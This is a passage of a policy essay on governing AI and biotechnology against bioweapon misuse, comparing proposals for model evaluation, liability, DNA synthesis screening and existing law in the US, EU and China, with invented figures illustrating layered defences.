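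The standard example is Evo, a model that predicts and designs genetic sequences. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data, and then published the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks, other scientists had trained the model further on data about viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were harmless, but the episode showed that the precaution could guarantee little. The possibility of further training also makes open-weight models harder to evaluate, because a useful test has to estimate what a model could do after someone alters it, as well as what it can do at release.

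Voluntary restraint is also hard to keep up among scientists. Google DeepMind at first let researchers use AlphaFold 3 only through a website. Scientists protested in an open letter that they could not check or build on the work, and within six months the company had released the code and offered the weights to academic researchers on request. The research group Epoch AI surveyed about 370 biological models and found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications described any safeguard. CSIS notes that many small, specialised tools don't need the controls that a powerful model does, so the figure overstates the gap in safeguards, though a gap probably remains.

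An American rule would have covered nearly all of the most powerful biological models in 2024. When Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications on biological models that year, 58 percent had an American author, as did 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. A national rule matters less if most models come from abroad, and an American one may cover fewer of the most powerful models now. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point to strong Chinese systems, including a protein model with 100 billion parameters from the company BioMap.

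### Who should pay

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that companies whose products create new and possibly catastrophic risks should bear some responsibility for managing them. They argue this partly because a company that pays for safeguards has costs its rivals can avoid, while the public would bear most of the losses from an attack. Companies can also revise their own promises. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its restrictions if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Early in 2026, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause in certain circumstances with reports and plans for reducing risk.

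The principle that the creator of a risk should pay suits a company with large revenues better than an academic group that earns little from its models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a government-run platform that would host such models, check users and monitor what they do. Taxpayers would presumably bear part of the cost, which is sensible but departs from the principle.

Liability is another way to assign the cost, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues set out two versions:

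- Under a negligence standard, developers would have to take reasonable care. SB 1047, the California bill that Ball opposed, is their model. It would have required a written safety protocol and tests before release, and a court would have presumed a developer who skipped them to be at fault unless the developer showed otherwise.
- Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Some lawyers compare AI models to wild animals, whose keepers are liable even after every precaution, on the theory that training never makes either fully predictable.

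In both versions a victim would still have to prove that the model's output helped cause the injury, which could be very hard after an epidemic. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want liability to reinforce advance requirements, because a lawsuit comes after the harm. The other Belfer report considers compulsory insurance, with premiums that fall as a developer's safeguards improve. For catastrophes it suggests borrowing from American nuclear law, under which the industry funds compensation up to a limit and the government provides protection above it. That would answer Ball's worry about bankrupt defendants, but the public would again pay for the worst cases.

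### What the proposals would require

The proposals differ in whom they would bind and at what point.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | To do what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024 | Developers of a narrow class of advanced biological models, whoever funds them | Undergo an independent evaluation and accept limits on access if the model proves dangerous | Before release |
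| Pannu, 2025 | Developers of biological models with capabilities that CAISI lists as concerning | Undergo evaluation and meet safety standards, which might forbid publishing weights | Before development and before release |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, on general-purpose models | Developers whose models pass thresholds for computing power and biological capability | Test for misuse, publish a safety framework, monitor use and report incidents | Before release, after major updates and during use |
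| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, on biological tools | Developers of the most advanced design tools | Document the risks of misuse | Before publishing weights or allowing unrestricted fine-tuning |
| Belfer Center | Developers of frontier models | Pay for audits by private firms that the government licenses | At no single fixed stage |
| CSIS | Developers of the most powerful biological design tools, including universities and non-profits | Submit the tools to tests led by CAISI | As the tools develop |

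Bloomfield and colleagues propose evaluating models trained on very large amounts of biological data with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. They would also evaluate models trained with less computing power but on especially sensitive data that few people have, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their ability to spread. Evaluators would set the danger thresholds in advance and would often test with harmless organisms, because trying to make a dangerous one would itself be risky. Officials would presume that models should be open, but an agency could restrict access to a model that failed, for instance by allowing its use only through the developer's servers.

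By late 2025 Pannu wanted Congress to let CAISI decide which capabilities matter and to revise the list at least every six months. That April, her colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had suggested a less AI-specific measure. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, the centre's one-page brief for Congress, called the risks at that time low and proposed extending the existing oversight of dangerous research to computational work and private laboratories. Such a rule would apply to research whether or not it used AI.

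The proposal from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues is the broadest. Under it, CAISI could write binding rules, fine companies that break them, and cover models with worrying biological abilities even if they fall below the general compute threshold. CSIS proposes much less. The government would learn from its tests what the strongest tools can do, but would gain no new power to stop a release.

The Belfer Center report on dual-use technology doubts that a federal agency could hire enough experts, since companies pay them far more. It prefers a scheme from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would set safety goals and license private firms to pursue them. These firms would test models, impose requirements and levy fines. They might go easy on their customers, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent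 this, the report proposes that developers fund the system without choosing or directly paying their own auditor, and that auditors face limits on later taking jobs at companies they have audited. Its less favoured alternative is a federal licence that a company would need before training, deploying or substantially changing a powerful model.

### Textbooks and search engines

Ball's comparison of software to textbooks suggests an objection of principle. If companies should be held responsible for lowering the expertise barrier, so should publishers, search engines and universities, which have been lowering it for much longer. That principle would require a licence for a microbiology textbook, so it is probably mistaken.

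Sherwood-Randall and colleagues measure uplift against existing resources, including textbooks. A rule triggered by uplift would therefore not cover a textbook or a model that only repeated what the textbook contained. It could cover a search engine that answered questions with a powerful language model, and that would be reasonable. However, this applies only to rules that measure uplift. A rule that used only a compute threshold could cover a model that adds nothing to a good library.

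Some evidence suggests that current models add something to existing sources. Amodei said in February 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced information about bioweapons that "can't be found on Google or can't be easily found in textbooks". He based this on his own company's tests of a competitor's product. The 2026 experiment with novices is better evidence, because the comparison group had the internet and still did much worse. But the experiment did not distinguish between finding an answer faster and finding one that no book contains.

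The main advantage of interactive help seems to be that it can address a particular person's mistakes. A chatbot can ask what happened in a failed experiment and suggest causes, which a published protocol cannot do because it is the same for every reader. In April 2025 researchers tested this ability with questions about problems in virology experiments, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test. The test involved no laboratory work, so it is stronger evidence about the quality of a model's advice than about hands-on skill.

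An AI model may therefore be more like a human expert whom a stranger asks for help than like a textbook. The expert can refuse, ask what the work is for or call the police, and most people would expect a conscientious expert to do so. AI companies would have a similar responsibility if they were required to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious ones. But governments don't license everyone who gives scientific advice, so the comparison supports rules about how a company behaves better than it supports requiring the company to get permission to operate.

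The tailored help a chatbot gives probably differs only in degree from what good human tutors have long offered. But the degree matters when anyone can get that help at any hour, at little cost, and with no human who might become suspicious. The difference is clearer for biological models, because a design they generate may not appear in any publication.

American law restricts some information directly. Certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it is created, even if no official has reviewed it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that biology has no equivalent. None of these proposals would create one for published science. Pannu does want controls on a small set of biological data that could train dangerous models, and the textbook objection partly applies to those controls, because restricting data that scientists would otherwise share resembles restricting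 a book more than testing a company's product does.

### Companies that ask for rules

Another objection concerns the motives of AI companies that support regulation. CSIS reports that Vice President J. D. Vance has urged scepticism towards large technology companies that call for it, because they can absorb heavy compliance costs that could ruin a start-up. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has made a similar complaint. The suspicion has some basis, since the licensed-auditor scheme comes partly from a founder of Anthropic and much of the evidence that models are dangerous comes from the companies' own tests.

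CSIS replies that concern about bioweapons extends beyond the companies that favour regulation. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who usually opposes AI rules, has acknowledged that this risk deserves special attention. This reply is weak because Meta can agree that the risk exists without supporting any particular law.

According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, while Google, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes that the legislature did not make. Their response is evidence against the claim that strict safety rules mainly protect large companies. These companies might still welcome mild rules that burden smaller rivals more, so a company's endorsement deserves more suspicion when the rule would barely burden it.

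Some advocates of these rules also have a reason to oppose them. Three of the *Science* article's authors helped write the paper that introduced Evo, and the rules they proposed could bind later models from their own field. Whatever a company's motives, independent tests can show whether its model helps novices, and most of these proposals would provide such tests.

Whether large companies gain depends heavily on how legislators write the duties. The Belfer Center would scale requirements to a model's capabilities and the risks of its deployment, so a small developer with a modest model would face lighter requirements. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also propose rewards, including tax credits, preference in government contracts and some protection from liability, for companies that exceed the minimum and prove it through independent audits. Large companies can most easily afford those audits,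 so a legislator who shares Vance's concern might keep the duties and leave out the rewards.

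## The case for both layers, and how to value the second

A legislator who finds merit in both cases can adopt both kinds of rule. The usual argument for this is defence in depth, in which a government sets up several imperfect barriers so that a later one may stop what an earlier one misses. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found experts converging on layers that span AI and biology, including model safeguards and synthesis screening. Ball, in his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin, described a similar approach as "a series of 95% solutions" to problems that have no complete solution.

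A second barrier helps only if it stops some people whom the first lets through. Model safeguards and material controls each have a fair chance of stopping people the other misses, because they fail in different circumstances. Most model safeguards stop working once a developer publishes the weights. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) add in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that biological models cannot refuse a dangerous request as a chatbot can, because they process sequences and cannot infer what the user intends. In either situation, a DNA supplier may still be able to question the customer. An AI company might also notice some attackers who never place a screened order.

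Some attackers could get past both layers. Chan and colleagues single out insiders, who can bypass verification and monitoring, and an insider may already work with the pathogen. A government has to rely on vetting laboratory staff and limiting the damage after a release to protect against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, lists reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses as ways to limit that damage.

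### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, two American think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, published an open letter titled *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The signatories write that online ordering of DNA has sped up vaccine development and given small teams abilities that once belonged to major institutions. But they also write that experts have recognised it for more than two decades as a point in the supply chain where a malicious buyer could do great harm. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards.

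The signatories cite AI mainly as a reason for urgency. They point to AI systems' success against virologists on laboratory questions. They call the evidence about the present danger "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that the knowledge barrier will erode.

The signatories asked Congress to require suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines to check both sequences and customers. Suppliers would also keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that the checks had missed. The signatories expected the records to deter some people as well. They wanted Congress to act in the session then under way, and suggested that states consider requirements modelled on existing federal and industry guidelines.

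The letter states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and its reasoning bears this out. Without the passage on AI, two premises remain: DNA orders are a weak point, and checking them is well understood and causes little disruption. These are enough to justify screening, and someone who expects little from AI can accept them as readily as someone who fears a catastrophe.

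The signatories hold very different views of AI. They include Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who head Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Kapoor, Baker and Ball, who was then a fellow at one of the organising think tanks. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre whose researchers want governments to evaluate biological AI models, also signed. So did executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, although the law would require companies like theirs to do the screening. A supplier that already screens may gain from a law that makes its rivals bear the same cost.

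Several of these people openly disagree about AI law. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities out of circulation is brittle and may gain only a few months. Ball told Wiblin that compute thresholds would become outdated, and that the law should instead select companies by their research and development spending.

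The letter's signatories ask nothing of AI developers, but they don't argue against regulating them either. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave up little by signing, since the direct costs of screening would fall on DNA suppliers and their customers. The letter is good evidence of agreement on screening, but it isn't evidence for or against adding rules on models.

Some signatories went further in their own statements. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wrote the day after signing that screening was "not the only guardrail" to rely on. She also wanted managed access, under which a developer limits a powerful tool to suitable users. Microsoft's AI chief also signed, and the company's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* calls screening essential but not comprehensive. It says governance should cover several control points as well as the most advanced models, but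 it proposes no new legal duty on the models themselves.

The organisers probably kept the letter narrow on purpose. In *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes one organiser, Josh Wentzel, calling the goal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Wentzel hoped the letter would help a Senate bill from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require synthetic DNA sellers to screen their orders and customers. The White House screening policy of November 2026 only partly achieved that goal, because it works through federal life sciences funding. In mid-November, the Congressional Research Service still listed the signatories' request among the steps Congress could take.

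### Anthropic's two-part framework

A week after the letter, Amodei's company published a plan for both layers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) describes duties on AI developers as the "upstream end" of the defence against biological threats, and measures in the rest of society as their complement.

The duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, and publish an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review the report. Companies would have 15 days to tell a government agency about a serious incident.

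Anthropic also sets out options for enforcement. If a company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards, the agency could fine the company or bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To limit this power, a legislature could require the agency to go to court for each remedy.

The other half of the framework is mostly technology-neutral. It includes mandatory screening by DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers, enforceable safety standards for privately funded research, and vetting of staff who handle the most dangerous pathogens. It also covers disease surveillance, stockpiles of protective equipment, and faster vaccine production. Like Batalis, Anthropic argues that such measures help regardless of where a threat comes from. It wants governments to start now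 because the systems take years to build.

One of the proposals would connect the two layers by having governments, AI companies and biotechnology companies share information about threats, with legal protection for doing so. An AI company's doubts about a user and a supplier's doubts about a customer might each be too weak to act on, but together they could justify a closer look.

The plan's duties on developers leave a gap for specialised biological models. A university group that builds a model for designing genomes would normally fall well below the revenue and spending limits, so those duties would not apply to it. Only the measures in the plan's other half, such as screening, would guard against misuse of its model. The duties on developers are also the politically harder half. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went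 far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that the company would be accused of trying to lock in its own dominance.

### What a second layer adds

Anthropic presents its resilience measures as priorities rather than finished designs, and does not estimate how much risk either half of its plan would remove. The letter's signatories also do not estimate how much model safeguards would add to screening. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show what such an estimate would require. Real tests give only partial figures for either layer, and the invented numbers should not be used in their place.

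In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts at biological misuse, screening covers 60. In the other 40, the attacker either needs no synthetic DNA or buys it from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Screening stops 90 percent of the 60 it covers, or 54, so 46 of the 100 get through. Model safeguards on their own would stop 25 of the 100.

Suppose also that the layers fail independently, so safeguards are just as likely to stop an attempt that passes screening as one that doesn't. Safeguards then stop a quarter of the 46 attempts that pass screening, and on average 34.5 of every 100 attempts pass both layers. Adding safeguards to screening therefore reduces the share of attempts that succeed by 11.5 percentage points.

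If a new law raises screening's coverage from 60 to 90 percent, screening stops 81 attempts and 19 pass. The same safeguards still stop a quarter of those, leaving 14.25, but they now add only 4.75 points because fewer attempts reach them. Anyone estimating what safeguards are worth therefore has to state how good the screening is.

### When both layers stop the same people

The independence assumption is convenient but may well be false. Without it, the gain from safeguards is the 25 attempts they stop minus those that screening would have stopped anyway. With the original 60 percent coverage, screening stops 54 attempts and misses 46. The gain could therefore be anywhere from zero, if screening would have stopped all 25, to the full 25, if screening would have missed them all, which would leave only 21 successful attempts.

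One reason to expect overlap is that attackers differ in experience. A novice may use a popular chatbot and order from a well-known supplier, where both layers are strongest, while a specialist may need neither. If 50 of the invented attempts are by novices and 50 by specialists, screening could stop 40 novices and 14 specialists, and safeguards could stop 24 novices and one specialist. The totals would still be 54 for screening and 25 for safeguards.

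Even if the layers fail independently within each group, safeguards add roughly 5.5 points instead of 11.5. Ten novices pass screening, and safeguards stop 48 percent of them, or 4.8. Safeguards also stop 2 percent of the 36 specialists who pass, or about 0.7.

| Invented case | Pass screening | Pass both layers | Points added by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage, independent failures | 46 | 34.5 | 11.5 |
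| 90% coverage, independent failures | 19 | 14.25 | 4.75 |
| 60% coverage, novices and specialists differ | 46 | 40.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% coverage, safeguards stop only people whom screening also stops | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 60% coverage, safeguards stop only people whom screening misses | 46 | 21 | 25 |

The overlap between the layers matters as much as the strength of either. If developers doubled the strength of their safeguards to stop 50 attempts, the safeguards would add 23 points, assuming they worked independently of screening. The original safeguards would add 25 points if they stopped only people whom screening missed. The doubled safeguards could still add nothing, because all 50 attempts could be among the 54 that screening already stops.

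Ball's "95% solutions" have the same weakness. Two checks that each stop 95 percent of attempts let through one in 400 if they fail independently. If they fail on the same attempts, they let through one in 20, the same as one check alone.

The two layers could also overlap less than they would if they were independent. An attacker whose local DNA supplier doesn't screen may still ask an American company's chatbot for help, and so may someone whose plan involves no synthetic DNA. An AI company could make its safeguards more valuable by giving particular attention to such plans. Extra effort on people whom a DNA supplier would refuse anyway would add little.

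Attempts at misuse are so rare that nobody can directly measure how much the two layers overlap. Testers could approximate the overlap by running the same simulated plans through both layers and recording where each plan fails. Testing chatbots and suppliers separately can't show this. Anthropic's proposal for independent stress tests of biosecurity safeguards comes close, as does Kapoor and Narayanan's suggestion that trusted experts try to misuse AI to find gaps in the later defences.

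The calculation also counts every attempt equally. If the attempts that pass both layers come mostly from specialists, those attempts are probably the most dangerous, and the second layer prevents less harm than its points suggest. The second layer can also hinder legitimate research, since a vaccine researcher may now face a refusal from the chatbot as well as a delay from the supplier.

### Choosing within "both"

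Recommending both layers can be a way to avoid choosing between them. Governments have limited money and few officials who understand both biology and AI, and legislatures can pass only so many bills. Kapoor and Narayanan make a version of this objection in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, arguing that the American government is bad at the patient work resilience requires, such as funding many agencies and getting them to cooperate. Restrictions on AI companies look more attractive because the executive can impose them alone and they burden the companies that create the risk. A government could therefore adopt the easy restrictions and neglect measures that would help more, even if the restrictions did not divert political attention.

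The two layers mostly draw on different budgets. AI companies would pay for much of the testing and monitoring of their models, while suppliers and their customers would pay for screening. Staff are harder to separate, since NIST would need specialists both to write the screening standards and, through CAISI, to test AI models.

A government can support both layers in principle and still rank the next steps. In the invented example, raising screening coverage from 60 to 90 percent lets 27 fewer attempts through, while adding independent safeguards to the original screening lets 11.5 fewer through. If the two cost the same, the government should extend screening first. Safeguards would be the better purchase only if they cost less than about two-fifths as much.

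The ranking can change as screening improves. Covering the last tenth of attempts would stop at most nine more, and some of those attackers may not need synthetic DNA, so better screening would not stop them. Safeguards might then be the cheaper way to stop more attempts, even though they add fewer points than before.

Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months' delay is a better argument against spending heavily on safeguards. If surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build, as Anthropic says, that delay is too short to build them, though it might be long enough to finish something already under way, such as an update to screening software. Kapoor and Narayanan are still open to some measures aimed at AI. They regard voluntary evaluation before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time, and they list transparency and auditing among their points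 of agreement with their opponents.

One reason to keep the two layers in separate bills is that screening may pass sooner on its own. It already has a bill with sponsors from both parties and support from some of the companies it would regulate. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledged that its proposed power to block models went beyond any proposal in Congress. A combined bill could lose the support of people like Kapoor, who signed the letter for compulsory screening but argues against restricting what AI companies may release.

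## Do AI-specific rules duplicate law already in force?

A separate bill on AI models is worth passing only if it would add something to existing law. Critics can argue that it wouldn't, because building a biological weapon is already a serious crime whether or not AI is involved, and the United States already registers and inspects the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. If these laws are enough, new duties on AI companies would create paperwork without reducing the risk.

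Strictly, two rules duplicate each other if they make the same people do the same thing at the same point. In a looser sense they need only share a purpose, but by that standard almost every preventive rule duplicates a criminal one. For example, the US Federal Select Agent Program's *About Us* page begins the programme's history in 1995, with the arrest of a microbiologist who had misrepresented the reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria. The microbiologist was convicted of mail and wire fraud. By 1995 federal law had banned biological weapons for five years, but dangerous bacteria were still easy to obtain legally. In 1996 Congress ordered the health department to list dangerous agents and register those who transferred them, and it tightened the rules again after the anthrax letters. Few people would now call the register redundant just because killing someone with plague was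 already illegal.

### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note for the United Nations, describes the treaty's test as one of type, quantity and purpose. Article I has no list of forbidden organisms. States may not develop, produce or keep agents or toxins in types or quantities that no peaceful purpose justifies, "whatever their origin or method of production". The treaty therefore bans a weapon designed with AI in 2026 just as it banned one that used a natural pathogen in 1975.

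The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, not companies or individuals. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities on its territory, but lets each choose its own laws for doing so. The treaty set up no inspectorate, and a long effort to negotiate a verification protocol failed. A state that suspects another can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council. Because the treaty leaves the means of prevention to governments, it can hardly make AI rules redundant. A legislature could reasonably treat testing AI models as one of those means.

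The United States carried out its part in 1990 with a criminal statute. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), usually cited as 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It also covers attempts, threats, conspiracies and knowingly assisting a foreign state or any organisation to do so. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for possessing a type or quantity of agent that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors don't have to prove a plan to attack anyone under that provision.

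The statute allows police to act well before a release, and it covers an attacker who uses AI as fully as one who uses a library. An AI law that made it a separate crime to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would only duplicate the existing statute.

The AI company's position is different because a model is not a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people also doesn't *knowingly* assist any particular attacker, at least until it learns what that customer is doing. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), comes closer. It forbids teaching others how to make a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about making one, but only if the person doing so intends the information to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The statute could apply to a developer who deliberately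 built a tutor for terrorists, but it would not apply to one who never checked whether an ordinary chatbot could teach the same material.

### Rules for laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of intent. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires individuals as well as organisations to hold a certificate of registration, with some exemptions. The programme covers 63 agents and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered entities, including commercial laboratories, and carried out 196 inspections. The FBI vets each person who works with the agents. *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, in the U.S. Code, sets a prison term of up to five years for transferring a select agent to someone the sender has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered. The programme reports no confirmed theft from a registered entity since 2003.

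The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* extends the list of 63 agents and toxins to genetically modified versions of the listed agents and to genetic material that can produce a listed virus in infectious form, which makes the list harder to outdate. If an AI system proposed a change to one of these viruses, whoever made the altered virus would need a certificate, but the proposal itself would not require one. The regulations define synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, so they don't cover a sequence stored on a computer or the program that wrote it.

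The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) replaces lists of agents with a test of risk. It covers work on any biological agent if the work might, for example, make the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function. If research only might meet the definition, they may fund it after an independent body has reviewed and recommended the project. The policy could therefore cover an organism that is on no list because a computer has only just designed it.

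The government enforces the policy through federal funding. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Each award must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, which exposes recipients who lie about it to fraud claims. An institution that takes any federal life sciences funding must assess all its life sciences research and report any risky work funded by other sources. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though a refusal may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. In a footnote, the U.S. government concedes that stopping such research everywhere would require further legislation, and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency group. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance, and an earlier suspension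 of federal funding for potentially dangerous work continues until they do.

The policy's treatment of computers bears most directly on duplication. A federally funded laboratory must follow the policy if it wants to build what a program designed, but the people who wrote the program or used it to produce the design usually need not. The White House science office will convene officials to monitor where AI and biology meet, but this places no duty on developers. The government considered the computational stage and chose, at least for now, not to regulate most of it. A rule on AI models would therefore mostly cover activity that the policy leaves out, with little duplication.

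The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA, which is aimed at suppliers and their customers, leaves the same gap. The Congressional Research Service found that no general statute underlies these separate measures. Outside the Select Agent Program, American oversight is a mixture of grant conditions, guidance and self-regulation. Batalis notes that the standard federal manual on laboratory safety is guidance with no regulatory force.

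Congress could write the missing statute about biology, as a critic of AI rules might suggest, but that statute might not cover AI companies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a unified law on high-risk biological research, alongside duties on AI developers. The law would set safety requirements for every laboratory, including cloud laboratories. It could close the gap for privately funded research, which is arguably the worst weakness in the American rules. But it would still apply to people who do biological research, and a company that runs a chatbot may do none. The Johns Hopkins proposal to extend research oversight to computational work would come closer to covering such a company, though it too concerns research projects and not a service sold to the public.

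### Europe's duties on the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, imposes duties that the American laboratory rules do not. "Systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Its application to specialised biological models is less certain.

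These duties have applied since August 2025. An EU package called the Digital Omnibus later delayed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review reported in August 2026 that it left these duties on schedule. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among the large-scale harms that providers must address. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The office intends to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those aren't enough.

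Article 55 is vague about how a provider should assess risk, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Companies may use the code to demonstrate compliance, though signing it is not conclusive proof. CSET (2025) explains that signatories must always consider four risks, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and compare the result with limits they set beforehand. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and assess it again.

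According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories also commit to sending the AI Office a report on the model before they place it on the market. Publishing the weights doesn't remove this commitment, because the code's exemption for open-source models concerns documentation and excludes models with systemic risk. Meta announced that it would not sign the code, but it still has to comply with the Act by other means.

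None of the biological rules requires anything like this, so the overlap with them is slight. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting ask the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. This would reduce the overlap further, because dangers that older models already pose would be left to other law. The experts wrote the chapter assuming it would bind about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

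Under the EU rules, CSET points out, each provider decides what level of risk is acceptable. Having to fix the limit in advance stops a company from relaxing it in the week of a launch, but the company can still choose a lax limit to begin with. The public may not find out, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only in some circumstances.

### California, New York and Washington

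California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

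The statute's definition of catastrophic risk closely fits biological misuse. It includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by providing "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion answers part of the textbook objection and limits duplication, because developers have no duty under this definition for such information.

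New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, which has no such ban. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

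In mid-November 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted no law creating broad powers to regulate AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. Bills have dealt with narrower matters, such as standards for the biological data that AI systems use. Companies otherwise rely on voluntary testing with CAISI and on their own promises. OpenAI, for example, published a governance framework in May 2026 that covers biological risks, and it has offered up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

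SB 53 duplicates some of these promises, since most large developers had published safety frameworks before California required them to. Under the law, a company that breaks its published framework can now face a penalty, and a developer without a framework has to write one. The gain is modest, but it matters because companies readily revise their own commitments.

### China

China has both technology-neutral and AI-specific rules, and its biosecurity law is broader than the American one. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, prohibits the development of biological weapons and classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk research, and they must get approval or register the work. These requirements apply regardless of who funds the research, so a privately funded laboratory in Shanghai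 has a general duty that a similar laboratory in Boston may not have.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to research or internal use. They require a security assessment when a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a condition written with political content in mind. A national AI safety framework updated in September 2025 warns that models could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it is guidance with no penalties. A Chinese developer therefore has binding duties before a public launch, but none clearly requires testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

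### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Before or after harm | Privately funded actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | Developing, making or keeping agents without a peaceful justification | Before and after | Only through each state's own law |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Anyone within US jurisdiction | Knowingly making, acquiring or holding an agent as a weapon, or trying to | After, or before once someone starts to act | Covered |
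| Select Agent Program | Individuals and organisations in the United States | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | Before | Covered |
| US research policy, July 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Research that could make an agent more dangerous | Before | Partly, at institutions that also take federal money |
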